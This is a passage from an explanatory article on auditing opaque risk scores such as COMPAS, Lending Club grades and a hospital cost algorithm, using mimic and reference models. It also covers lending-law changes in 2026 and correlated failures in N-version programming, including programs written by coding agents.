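To estimate the variances, the researchers split the records into training, validation and test sets many times, trained both models on each split, and measured how much the contributions varied. The covariance matters because both models are trained on the same people's records, so their errors tend to be correlated. Suppose each contribution at age 50 has a variance of 0.01 and the covariance is 0.006. The interval is then the difference ± 0.18, so a difference of 0.2 counts as real. Without the covariance, the interval would be ± 0.28 and the auditor would miss that difference. Each interval covers only one value of one input, so an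 auditor who inspects a whole curve should expect some false alarms.

### Checks on two scores with known inputs

For the weapon score, the researchers knew the exact formula:

score = 3 × suspicious object + 1 × sight of criminal activity + 1 × bulge in clothing

Each term is 1 if the officer recorded that reason for the stop and 0 if not. Tan and colleagues applied the formula to 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic on 40 inputs. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy test because the formula is additive, the data contained all its inputs, and the scores had no errors.

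The Chicago test was closer to a real audit. The police had released 16 facts about each person and said the score used only eight, which did not include race or sex. The mimic received all 16 and gave almost no weight to the other eight, which supports the police's account. The outcome model did give those eight weight, so the police had left out information that would have helped to predict shootings.

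Such a result doesn't show that a score is free of racial bias. If a score uses a stand-in for race, such as neighbourhood, and the auditor's data include it, the mimic will give weight to neighbourhood and none to race, but the score could still disadvantage one group.

In the earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues acknowledge a complication in the Chicago comparison. The outcome model used all 16 inputs, which changed the weights it gave to the eight that the score used. They recommend training two outcome models, one on all the available inputs and one on only those the score uses. The first shows what the score's makers could have learned, and the second gives a fairer comparison for each input.

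### Lending Club

Lending Club graded loans from A1 to G5 and published records of them. Tan and colleagues studied loans from 2007 to 2011, all of which had run their course. The earlier version reports the differences by input:

| Input | Mimic of the loan grade | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Almost no effect | Strong effect on default |
| Purpose of the loan | Almost no effect | Highest risk for small businesses, lowest for weddings |
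| FICO credit score | Little difference between 750 and 800 | Very low risk near 800 |
| Interest rate | Risk rises about twice as steeply | Risk rises steadily |

The researchers suspected that the company ignored income because applicants report it themselves and could easily lie. But the interest rate makes it doubtful that the company ignored income at all. Lending Club set a loan's rate largely by its grade, so the rate was a result of the score, not an input to it. A mimic given the rate can infer the grade almost directly, so it will rely little on income even if the company used it. Before training a mimic, an auditor should remove any data that the score determined.

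In the published paper's outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008 than for later ones. The mimic showed the same pattern much more weakly. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club was slow to update its model as the housing crisis unfolded. Hindsight could also explain the gap, because the outcome model learned from defaults that happened after the company had graded the loans. To test whether the company was slow, an auditor would train a new outcome model for each year, using only the repayments known by then.

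### What the comparison found in COMPAS

The COMPAS mimic and the outcome model agreed about the number of prior offences and, between the ages of 20 and 70, about age. For 18- and 19-year-olds the mimic gave a low risk, whereas the outcomes suggested that this group's risk was the highest of all. The mimic rated Black defendants as riskier than the outcomes supported and white defendants as less risky. It also rated women too high and men too low. (The outcomes are arrests, which may themselves reflect biased policing.)

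Some of these groups were small. Only 3% of the records were for people aged 18 to 20, and 19% were for women. The models also differed for people over 70, but they made up only 0.5% of the records, or roughly 30 people. The earlier version of the paper found too little evidence of this difference, but the published version reports some.

The finding about sex is also more limited than it seems. In the earlier version, the researchers put the two models in common units by dividing each input's contribution by its standard deviation. For an input with only two values, this removes any difference in size between the models, so the result can show that they pointed in opposite directions but not how much they differed.

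Tan and colleagues offered several explanations for the differences. The makers of COMPAS may have had little data on very young or old people, or may have kept the formula simple at the extremes. COMPAS may also handle combinations of inputs badly. When the researchers allowed for interactions between pairs of inputs, they found strong ones between being very young and each of sex, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. Finally, COMPAS may have used information that ProPublica's data lacked.

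### The test for missing inputs

Suppose COMPAS adds points for a drug problem, and people with drug problems reoffend more often. If the data don't include drug problems, the mimic will underestimate these people's scores and the outcome model will underestimate their risk, so both models will make large errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors. A correlation near zero suggests that the data include every important input.

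| Score | Scale | Mimic's typical error | Correlation of errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.01 | 0.10 to 0.13 |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.60 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 17.2 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Weapon score | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, the square root of the mimic's average squared error. Only COMPAS failed the test. Even an important missing input can produce a correlation of only about 0.1, because most of an outcome model's error comes from the unpredictability of people's lives. The correlation is a warning sign that something may be missing, but it doesn't measure how much.

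The mimic's poor fidelity gives a better idea of that. COMPAS scores had a standard deviation of 2.8, so a model that gave everyone the average score would have a typical error of 2.8. The mimic's error was 2.01, which means it accounted for only about half of the variance in the scores. A more flexible random forest did no better, at 2.02, so the mimic's additive form was probably not the cause. The number of records probably wasn't either, since adding 3,000 people reduced the error only to 1.98 and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

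A pass doesn't prove that the auditor's data includes every input the score uses. The test detects a missing input only if the score uses it and it also predicts the outcome. Suppose COMPAS added points for an answer that had nothing to do with reoffending. Leaving that answer out wouldn't make the outcome model less accurate, so the two models' errors wouldn't be correlated, and the test wouldn't detect a fault that an audit should find.

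Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, used the vendor's documentation to work out what the public data lacked. The general COMPAS score combines two ages with summaries of 26 questionnaire items. The public data contained the four items on criminal involvement but none of the 22 on work, education and drug use. Rudin and colleagues thought that Tan's team probably had the right kind of model, but they rejected the team's results as invalid because a mimic model without the missing items will assign their effects to the variables it does include.

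Race is the clearest case, since COMPAS doesn't take race as an input. Suppose the score adds one point for being unemployed, and 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants are unemployed. A mimic built without employment data will give Black defendants an extra 0.2 points for their race, and an auditor would be wrong to conclude from this that COMPAS penalises race directly.

The missing questionnaire items are less of a problem for the comparison than for the mimic alone. The outcome model lacks the same items, so it will also use race as a stand-in for unemployment, to the extent that unemployment predicts arrest. Subtracting one model's results from the other's leaves a gap between scores and outcomes for people with the same recorded age and criminal history. That gap is still evidence of overprediction for Black defendants, whichever questionnaire items produce it. The missing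 items mainly undermine claims about how COMPAS works internally, including the claim that it treats teenagers leniently.

Other reconstructions contradict that last claim. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) summarises work by the law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin on the separate COMPAS score for violent crime. They attributed roughly 60% of that score to age and found that the score fell steeply between ages 18 and 30. Rudin and colleagues also found that being young raises the general score. These results and the mimic's could both be accurate if teenagers' missing answers about work and drugs earned them fewer points than older defendants' answers did.

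### ProPublica's verdict and the shape of the age curve

ProPublica's 2016 investigation made two separate arguments that COMPAS was biased. Before that, Eric Holder, as Attorney General, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study possible bias in the tests used at sentencing, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016).

The first argument was based on comparing scores directly with outcomes. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) recounts that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were almost twice as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk rating.

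For the second argument, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, in effect a mimic of COMPAS, that predicted COMPAS ratings from race, age, criminal history and other facts. It found that Black defendants got higher ratings even when the other facts were the same. The regression treated the effect of age as linear. Rudin and colleagues believe that this assumption was wrong and invalidated the finding about race.

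They needed a way to isolate age without having the missing questionnaire items. According to the vendor's guide, COMPAS adds up its inputs, and only the two ages (current age and age at first arrest) can lower a score. The lowest score at any given age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal record before the current arrest and no points from the questionnaire. Rudin and colleagues plotted everyone's unrounded score against age and traced the bottom edge of the cloud of points. If age had a straight-line effect, the edge would be straight. It was clearly bent:

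| Age | Estimated fall in the general score per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 33 | 0.056 |
| 33 to 50 | 0.032 |
| Over 50 | 0.021 |

The bend in the curve matters for race because the Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. A straight line fits the steep early part of the curve badly, and giving weight to race can offset some of the regression's error.

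Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race to a random forest reduced the typical error from 0.533 to 0.524, and three other kinds of model improved by similarly small amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. A gap between two groups can matter a good deal to their members even if accounting for it does little to improve overall prediction. If half of the defendants were Black, a fall in error from 0.533 to 0.524 would be consistent with an average gap of about 0.2 points between Black and white defendants with otherwise similar records. On the researchers' curve, that gap equals the effect of being three and a half years younger. The method also assumes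 that at nearly every age someone has no points from the questionnaire, and the researchers could not check this for the work and drug items.

Using the edge-tracing method, Rudin and colleagues also found people with long, violent records who had the lowest possible score for violence, including one with 40 prior charges. Missing data could explain a score that looks too high, but it could hardly explain these low scores because, according to the vendor, nothing in the questionnaire can subtract points. The researchers suspected data entry errors but could not confirm this without the formula.

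### The vendor's replies

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's findings, arguing mainly that its scores were equally well calibrated for both races. Some outside researchers sided with Northpointe. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

The company was just as unhappy with Rudin's team, although the team's results partly helped it. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes the company's response, which said that the formula in its guide was a "clearly informal description" and that discussing how it transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the effect of age in the real formula is nonlinear, as they had inferred.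 They also asked how readers were supposed to know that a printed equation was informal.

Two of the company's technical objections were stronger. It pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin's team had counted charges. When the team switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, so counting charges had obscured part of how COMPAS works. The company also noted that the models meant to exclude age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to age. The team replied that it could find no separate effect of age at first arrest. Both objections improved the team's reconstruction or at least tested it properly.

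### Simpler rivals

Other researchers tested whether something simpler could do the same job as COMPAS, without examining how COMPAS works internally. Rudin and colleagues tried a rule that uses only age and predicts that anyone aged 24 or under will be arrested within two years. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants. The age rule is therefore biased under ProPublica's first standard. COMPAS had larger gaps, so age can account for only part of them. Rudin and colleagues suggest that criminal history may account for the rest.

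Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, used a model with two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports 67% accuracy for this model and 65% for COMPAS. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, this model and COMPAS were almost identical in their racial bias. A model with seven inputs did no better than the two-input model, at 66.6% accuracy.

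This is good evidence that the rest of the questionnaire adds little accuracy for these defendants. It doesn't show that COMPAS is itself a two-input formula, because models with similar accuracy can still disagree about many individuals. An auditor would have to compare the two models' ratings case by case to find out whether they give high ratings to the same people.

The vendor, equivant, disputed the comparison in its *Official Response to Science Advances*. Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 features, but equivant said that its risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess people's needs. Rudin and colleagues later counted up to 26 items behind the violence score. The counts may differ because one input can summarise several answers. The company also suspected that the researchers had developed and tested the small model on the same data,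 which would inflate its accuracy. A model with two inputs is much less likely to overfit than one with many, and a later study with its own small model found nothing to support the suspicion. Finally, equivant said the equal accuracy confirmed that COMPAS works well. Equal accuracy is compatible with that, but it gives a court no reason to prefer a secret formula to a public one.

For a human baseline, Dressel and Farid also showed 400 online volunteers short descriptions of 50 defendants each. The volunteers' average accuracy was 62%. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got a similar result, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a small statistical model.

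But the original set-up had helped the volunteers. They learned after every answer whether they had been right, and almost half of the defendants had reoffended, so the overall rate was easy to guess. Lin and colleagues changed the task to predicting arrests for violent crime, which were recorded for only 11% of defendants. COMPAS and the small statistical model were both right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, even though the instructions repeatedly told them the true rate. A rule that predicts no violent arrests would also be right 89% of the time, so these results are better evidence that people overestimate risk than that COMPAS is skilled.

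People also made poor use of extra information. In a test on data from another risk tool, LSI-R, volunteers without feedback read fuller descriptions of offenders, including details such as work and drug use. In one group of offenders, the half that the volunteers rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went on to reoffend, little better than chance. The half that LSI-R rated riskiest contained 74%, and the half picked by a statistical model contained 80%. Dressel and Farid's team contested the new results, according to Scientific American. The results weaken the claim that untrained people can match a risk score, since judges rarely get prompt feedback. They don't weaken the two-input model's challenge to COMPAS, because Lin and colleagues' own small model matched or beat COMPAS on both tasks.

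## When does a discrepancy show bias or fragility?

A discrepancy is evidence of bias or fragility only after the auditor has ruled out more ordinary causes, such as chance or a mistake in the reference model. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to approve or refuse personal loans. An auditor runs 1,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B, through both the system and an equally accurate reference model.

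| Decision (invented figures) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 280 | 185 |
| Only the system approves | 20 | 15 |
| Only the reference approves | 20 | 75 |
| Both refuse | 180 | 225 |

The system approves 300 people in group A (60%) and 200 in group B (40%), so its approval ratio is 0.67. The reference approves 300 and 260, for a ratio of 0.87. The system fails the four-fifths rule, the customary 0.80 threshold in American employment law, and the reference passes. Both would fail the 0.90 threshold that the monitor used for Upstart.

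The ratios justify a closer look at the system, but they don't show that it wrongly refused anyone, because the groups may differ in the share of members who would repay.

### Chance

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the applicants on whom the models disagree:

statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of people only the reference approves, and c is the number only the system approves. The statistic is (75 − 15)² ÷ (75 + 15) = 40 for group B and zero for group A. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value of 40 or more would occur less than once in a billion times.

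Chance in the choice of applicants is therefore a poor explanation for group B's result. The test doesn't show the cause or which model is right. The statistic also depends on sample size, so with a tenth as many applicants and the same proportions, it would be only 4.

The system's outputs may also vary between runs. To measure this, the auditor resubmits all 1,000 applications unchanged. If ten decisions change, that variation is too small to explain a difference of 60 approvals.

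### Rival explanations and their checks

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Resubmit unchanged applications and apply McNemar's test | Decisions change on resubmission, or disagreements go both ways about equally |
| Different data | Retrain the reference on data like the system's | The reference approves fewer people in group B |
| Inputs the reference lacks | Add those inputs and retrain | The reference moves towards the system's decisions and becomes more accurate |
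| A different target | Retrain the reference to predict what the system predicts | The reference moves towards the system's decisions |
| An error in the reference | Measure its accuracy for each group and trace some cases by hand | It is less accurate for group B, or it misreads an input |
| Several equally accurate models | Train many references with different random starts | Approvals in group B vary widely among them |
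| Fragility | Make tiny changes that shouldn't matter | The system's decisions change far more often than the reference's |
| Bias | Compare the system's mistakes in each group | The system wrongly refuses more of group B's good borrowers |

Several causes can operate at once, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. Tan and colleagues acknowledged that they needed further tests to tell which of their explanations for the COMPAS differences was right.

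Two sound models can disagree because they were trained on different data. The detectors in FakeFinder were trained on face swaps, so a detector trained on other kinds of fake would disagree with them about many videos. In the loan example, the bank's system might have been trained on loans made during a recession and the reference on later ones. If a reference retrained on the recession loans approves about 200 people in group B, the difference in training data explains the gap. The bank would still be refusing people on outdated evidence, but the remedy would be to retrain its system on newer data.

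The bank may also know something the auditor doesn't, such as how much each applicant already owes it. If adding those debts to the reference makes it more accurate and removes the gap, there was a reason to refuse more of group B. But a missing input can explain the gap without justifying it. If the input is the applicant's neighbourhood, adding it may remove the gap because the reference now treats group B as badly as the system does.

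Two models can also disagree because they predict different outcomes. Upstart's model predicts early repayment as well as default, so a reference model that predicts only default will sometimes disagree with it. Retraining the reference model on both outcomes would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference, but not whether the lender chose a fair target.

Finally, the reference may be wrong. If it treats a blank debt field as zero, and group B's applicants leave the field blank more often, it will approve too many of them. An auditor could find this error by tracing 20 of the 75 disputed cases by hand.

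### Predictive multiplicity

Several models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. One measure of it is:

ambiguity = people whose decision differs under at least one equally accurate model ÷ all people

In the invented example, the two models disagree about 130 of 1,000 applicants, so ambiguity is at least 13%. Testing more models can raise this minimum but not lower it.

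Suppose the auditor trains 20 more references on the same data, changing only their random starting weights, and all are as accurate as the system. If each approves between 250 and 270 people in group B, the system's 200 is unusual and needs an explanation. If they approve anywhere from 190 to 270, randomness in training could have produced the system's result.

The second pattern makes it harder to claim that the system wrongly refused a particular person, since another equally accurate model might have refused them too. But it also weakens the bank's defence, because if an equally accurate model can approve 270 people in group B, the bank can't say it had to approve only 200 to be accurate.

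### Fragility

The auditor next rounds every income to the nearest hundred dollars, which moves no income by more than $50, and runs the applications again. In the invented results, this changes 12% of the system's decisions and 2% of the reference's. If the system's estimate of risk changed smoothly with income, rounding would affect only people very close to the cutoff, and 120 applicants are unlikely to be that close. Its estimate probably jumps sharply at particular incomes. The reference's 2% roughly indicates how many changes are hard to avoid on this task.

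But rounding also makes every applicant look like someone who estimated their income. People who estimate tend to give round numbers, and a model may have learned to treat those as less reliable. The auditor can check for this by adding or subtracting a random amount of up to $50 instead of rounding. If about 12% of decisions still change, the system is fragile to small changes in income.

The figure doesn't show which of an applicant's two decisions was right or why group B's approval rate is low. If equal numbers of group B's decisions change in each direction, the system still approves about 200 people, and the auditor should report the low approval rate and the arbitrary decisions as separate faults. If most of the 120 changes affect group B, that group also receives more of the arbitrary decisions.

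Fragility also matters when the auditor investigates a single refusal. Rounding changed almost as many of the system's decisions as the 130 on which the models disagreed, so the auditor should first check that the system still refuses the application after several small changes to it.

### Bias

To test for bias, the auditor needs to know who would have repaid. Suppose other lenders made similar loans to the people the bank refused and shared the results. Both models turn out to judge 80% of each group correctly and make the same number of each kind of mistake in group A.

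| Applicants (invented figures) | Group A, either model | Group B, system | Group B, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 260 | 190 | 220 |
| Would repay, refused | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Would default, approved | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Would default, refused | 140 | 210 | 180 |

The system refuses 32% of group B's good borrowers (90 of 280) but only 19% of group A's (60 of 320). Among the people it approves, 5% of group B default, compared with 13% of group A. This is good evidence that the system holds group B to a stricter standard, but it isn't conclusive. Approved members of group B could default less often because more of them are very safe borrowers, so the auditor should also compare people from both groups who received nearly the same score. These figures don't show that anyone intended to discriminate.

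Calling the models "equally accurate" leaves out how much each result earns or costs the bank. The reference model approves 60 more people in group B, of whom 30 repay and 30 default. These results cancel out in the accuracy figure, but a default may cost a bank several times what a good loan earns. The bank could fairly object that switching models would be expensive, but it would then have to explain why it accepts a 13% default rate among the people it approves in group A.

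### How a change of target exposed bias in health care

American hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital, including the score's inputs, the scores and the patients' later health. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis.

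The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. But the algorithm predicted medical costs, not illness, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients' costs later averaged $35,541 a year and white patients' $34,059.

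Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of costs underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers point to barriers to care, distrust and possible discrimination by doctors as reasons for the gap.

To test whether the target caused the gap, the researchers trained three new models with the same patients, inputs and training method but different targets. None of the models used race. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest in data held out from training.

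| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This design rules out most of the rival explanations. Different data or missing inputs can't account for the rise from 14.1% to 26.7%, because the models used the same data and the same inputs. Comparing the hospital's own algorithm with a new model trained on illness would not have separated the effect of the target from the effects of other differences between the two. Changing the target did make the model worse at finding the most expensive patients.

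The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't known in advance, so the figure measures the disparity rather than the effect of retraining.

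Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that followed the scores without regard to race. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

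### Less discriminatory alternatives in lending

In American lending, a reference model can be part of a legal argument. Under disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Relman Colfax sets out three steps. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group? Does it serve a legitimate business need? If so, could a less discriminatory alternative still serve that need? In court, the lender has to prove the business need, and the person suing has to show that the alternative exists.

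Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, did not treat the racial gap in approvals as proof of a violation. It measured the gap without adjusting for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate criterion might have a fairer alternative. It would have rejected an alternative that created a significant new gap for another group or predicted a group's risk meaningfully less accurately.

The dispute with Upstart was about how much accuracy an alternative model may lose. Relman Colfax, the monitor, estimated that the average error of Upstart's model was uncertain by 5 to 10 points on Upstart's own scale. Model 2, the alternative it favoured, had an error 4.8 points higher, so the monitor considered its performance comparable. Model 4, another alternative, would have raised every tested group's approval ratio to at least 0.90. But its error was 15.3 points higher, and the estimated profit for lenders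 and investors fell by 12.2%, so the monitor did not recommend it.

Upstart instead measures the difference between the two models directly, along with the uncertainty in that difference. This is the better way to detect a small difference, because both models are scored on the same hard-to-predict loans and much of the noise cancels out. But the monitor's point was that a real difference can still be too small to matter.

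The monitor had some evidence for this. In an experiment with simplified models, an alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the original's on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. The test was imperfect because the monitor had used later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned that lenders will rarely adopt an alternative if it has to match the original exactly, because developers tune the original to the same measure used in the comparison. Upstart argued that the monitor's approach would reduce accuracy too much and proposed its own method for reducing the gap, which the monitor did not validate.

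### The rules in 2026

Federal support for such searches weakened in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977, but the new version rejects it. It covers neutral criteria only when they act as stand-ins for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes the amendments as clarifying what the statute requires. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that they contradict 50 years of consistent interpretation. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according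 to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court upheld them in 2015. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but NCLC notes that this wouldn't undo the Court's ruling. Some states also allow such claims for other kinds of credit. In the invented example, ratios of 0.67 and 0.87 could therefore support a claim about a mortgage. For a personal loan, the applicant would need a state law that allows the claim or a court willing to reject the CFPB's interpretation.

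Courts may change this again. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the CFPB's rule, and Relman Colfax is among its lawyers. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October. Its lawyers come from NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund, which helped appoint Upstart's monitor.

Lenders are also challenging state rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. This objection bears directly on less discriminatory alternatives, because someone has to consider race when choosing among models, even if the chosen model does not use race to judge any applicant.

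### Reference models trained on biased outcomes

An outcome model can reproduce any bias in the outcomes it learns from. Suppose the invented bank used to charge group B higher interest, and the larger payments pushed some borrowers into default. A reference model trained on those records will refuse people who would have repaid at a fair rate. An auditor who treats the model's 260 approvals as the right number will underestimate the harm.

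Common fairness measures don't solve this problem. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can have equal error rates or be calibrated and still preserve bias already present in the recorded outcomes. In the health-care study, the new model trained on cost selected a top group that was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the hospital's algorithm. An auditor who had only the new model for comparison might have concluded that the hospital's algorithm favoured Black patients.

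A reference that is biased against a group can still provide a minimum estimate of how far the system disadvantages that group. If the reference has inherited a bias against group B and still approves 60 more of that group's applicants than the system does, a fair model would probably approve even more. The COMPAS comparison is similar, since arrests may overstate Black defendants' risk and the scores were higher than the arrests implied. But the records can also be biased in a group's favor. If loan officers once approved only the strongest applicants from group B, the records will show that group repaying unusually well, and the reference may be too lenient toward it.

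Auditors can also compare groups on several outcome measures with different weaknesses. Obermeyer and colleagues looked beyond diagnoses and found that, at the same risk score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. A flaw in one measure is unlikely to explain all these differences. The true gap may be larger, because people with poor access to care have fewer diagnoses and laboratory tests.

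Better data on outcomes would help settle whether a discrepancy shows bias. A lender could approve a random sample of the applicants its system refuses and see who repays, although it would have to bear the losses from any extra defaults. Without such a trial, Relman Colfax found it impractical to estimate how Upstart's rejected applicants would have performed.

Paired inputs avoid the problem because they don't require outcome data. But in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) warn that few aspects of a person's identity are as easy to vary as a name, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination. They recommend setting out a causal model of how bias enters the data, then calculating how much the conclusion would change if the unobserved bias were stronger or weaker. The auditor can't fully test the model's assumptions, but others can see and dispute them.

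The search for less discriminatory alternatives depends less on unbiased outcome data, because the bank already uses its repayment records to defend its system. If another model does as well on those records and approves more of group B, the bank can't use them to justify the gap. The gap is then avoidable by the bank's own standard, though the alternative may still be unfair.

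## Why can two models agree and both be wrong?

Two models can agree and both be wrong because some cases mislead almost any model, and because models often learn from the same data. For example, Upstart's model and the monitor's leading alternatives all overpredicted default. Engineers once hoped that separate development would make shared mistakes rare, and an experiment in the 1980s tested this on ordinary software.

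### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer is used. The method relies on the versions failing independently, so that two rarely fail on the same input. Some advocates also wanted to use it for differential testing, and to treat an output as correct whenever two versions agreed.

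In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities write the same program from one specification, and told them not to discuss the work among themselves. The simple anti-missile program read simulated radar data and produced 241 true-or-false results, including whether to launch an interceptor. Each student's version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

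The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two inputs eight of them did. To work out how many shared failures chance would produce, the researchers used each program's own failure rate, p:

P(none fail) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

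For a million inputs this gives about 126 shared failures, a tenth of the number observed. The common faults the researchers analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply learned them from the same teachers.

Some of these faults were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

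### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They objected that the student programmers had worked without a rigorous method, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also said their own experiments had turned out differently.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult tests. UCLA's latest study had counted identical faults in the code, but quite different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and voting breaks down when they do.

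A NASA-led repeat of the experiment did more to settle the argument. It used 20 programs, 921,000 inputs and development methods close to the critics' own, and it also found that the programs didn't fail independently. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published it as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors.

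Voting did make the original programs more reliable. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. Someone who assumed that the programs failed independently, at the same individual rates, would have expected the three together to fail on only about one.

AI systems that write programs also share failures. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models that can write and test software. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests came from several companies' models and used three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they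 needed the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual programs' failures, and two better programs would usually outvote it. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been 173, so voting helped much less than the first comparison suggests.

### A formula for false agreement

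Gorbett and colleagues show how often two models will accept the same false claim when they judge claims true or false:

false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent, and positive if the models tend to accept the same false claims. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

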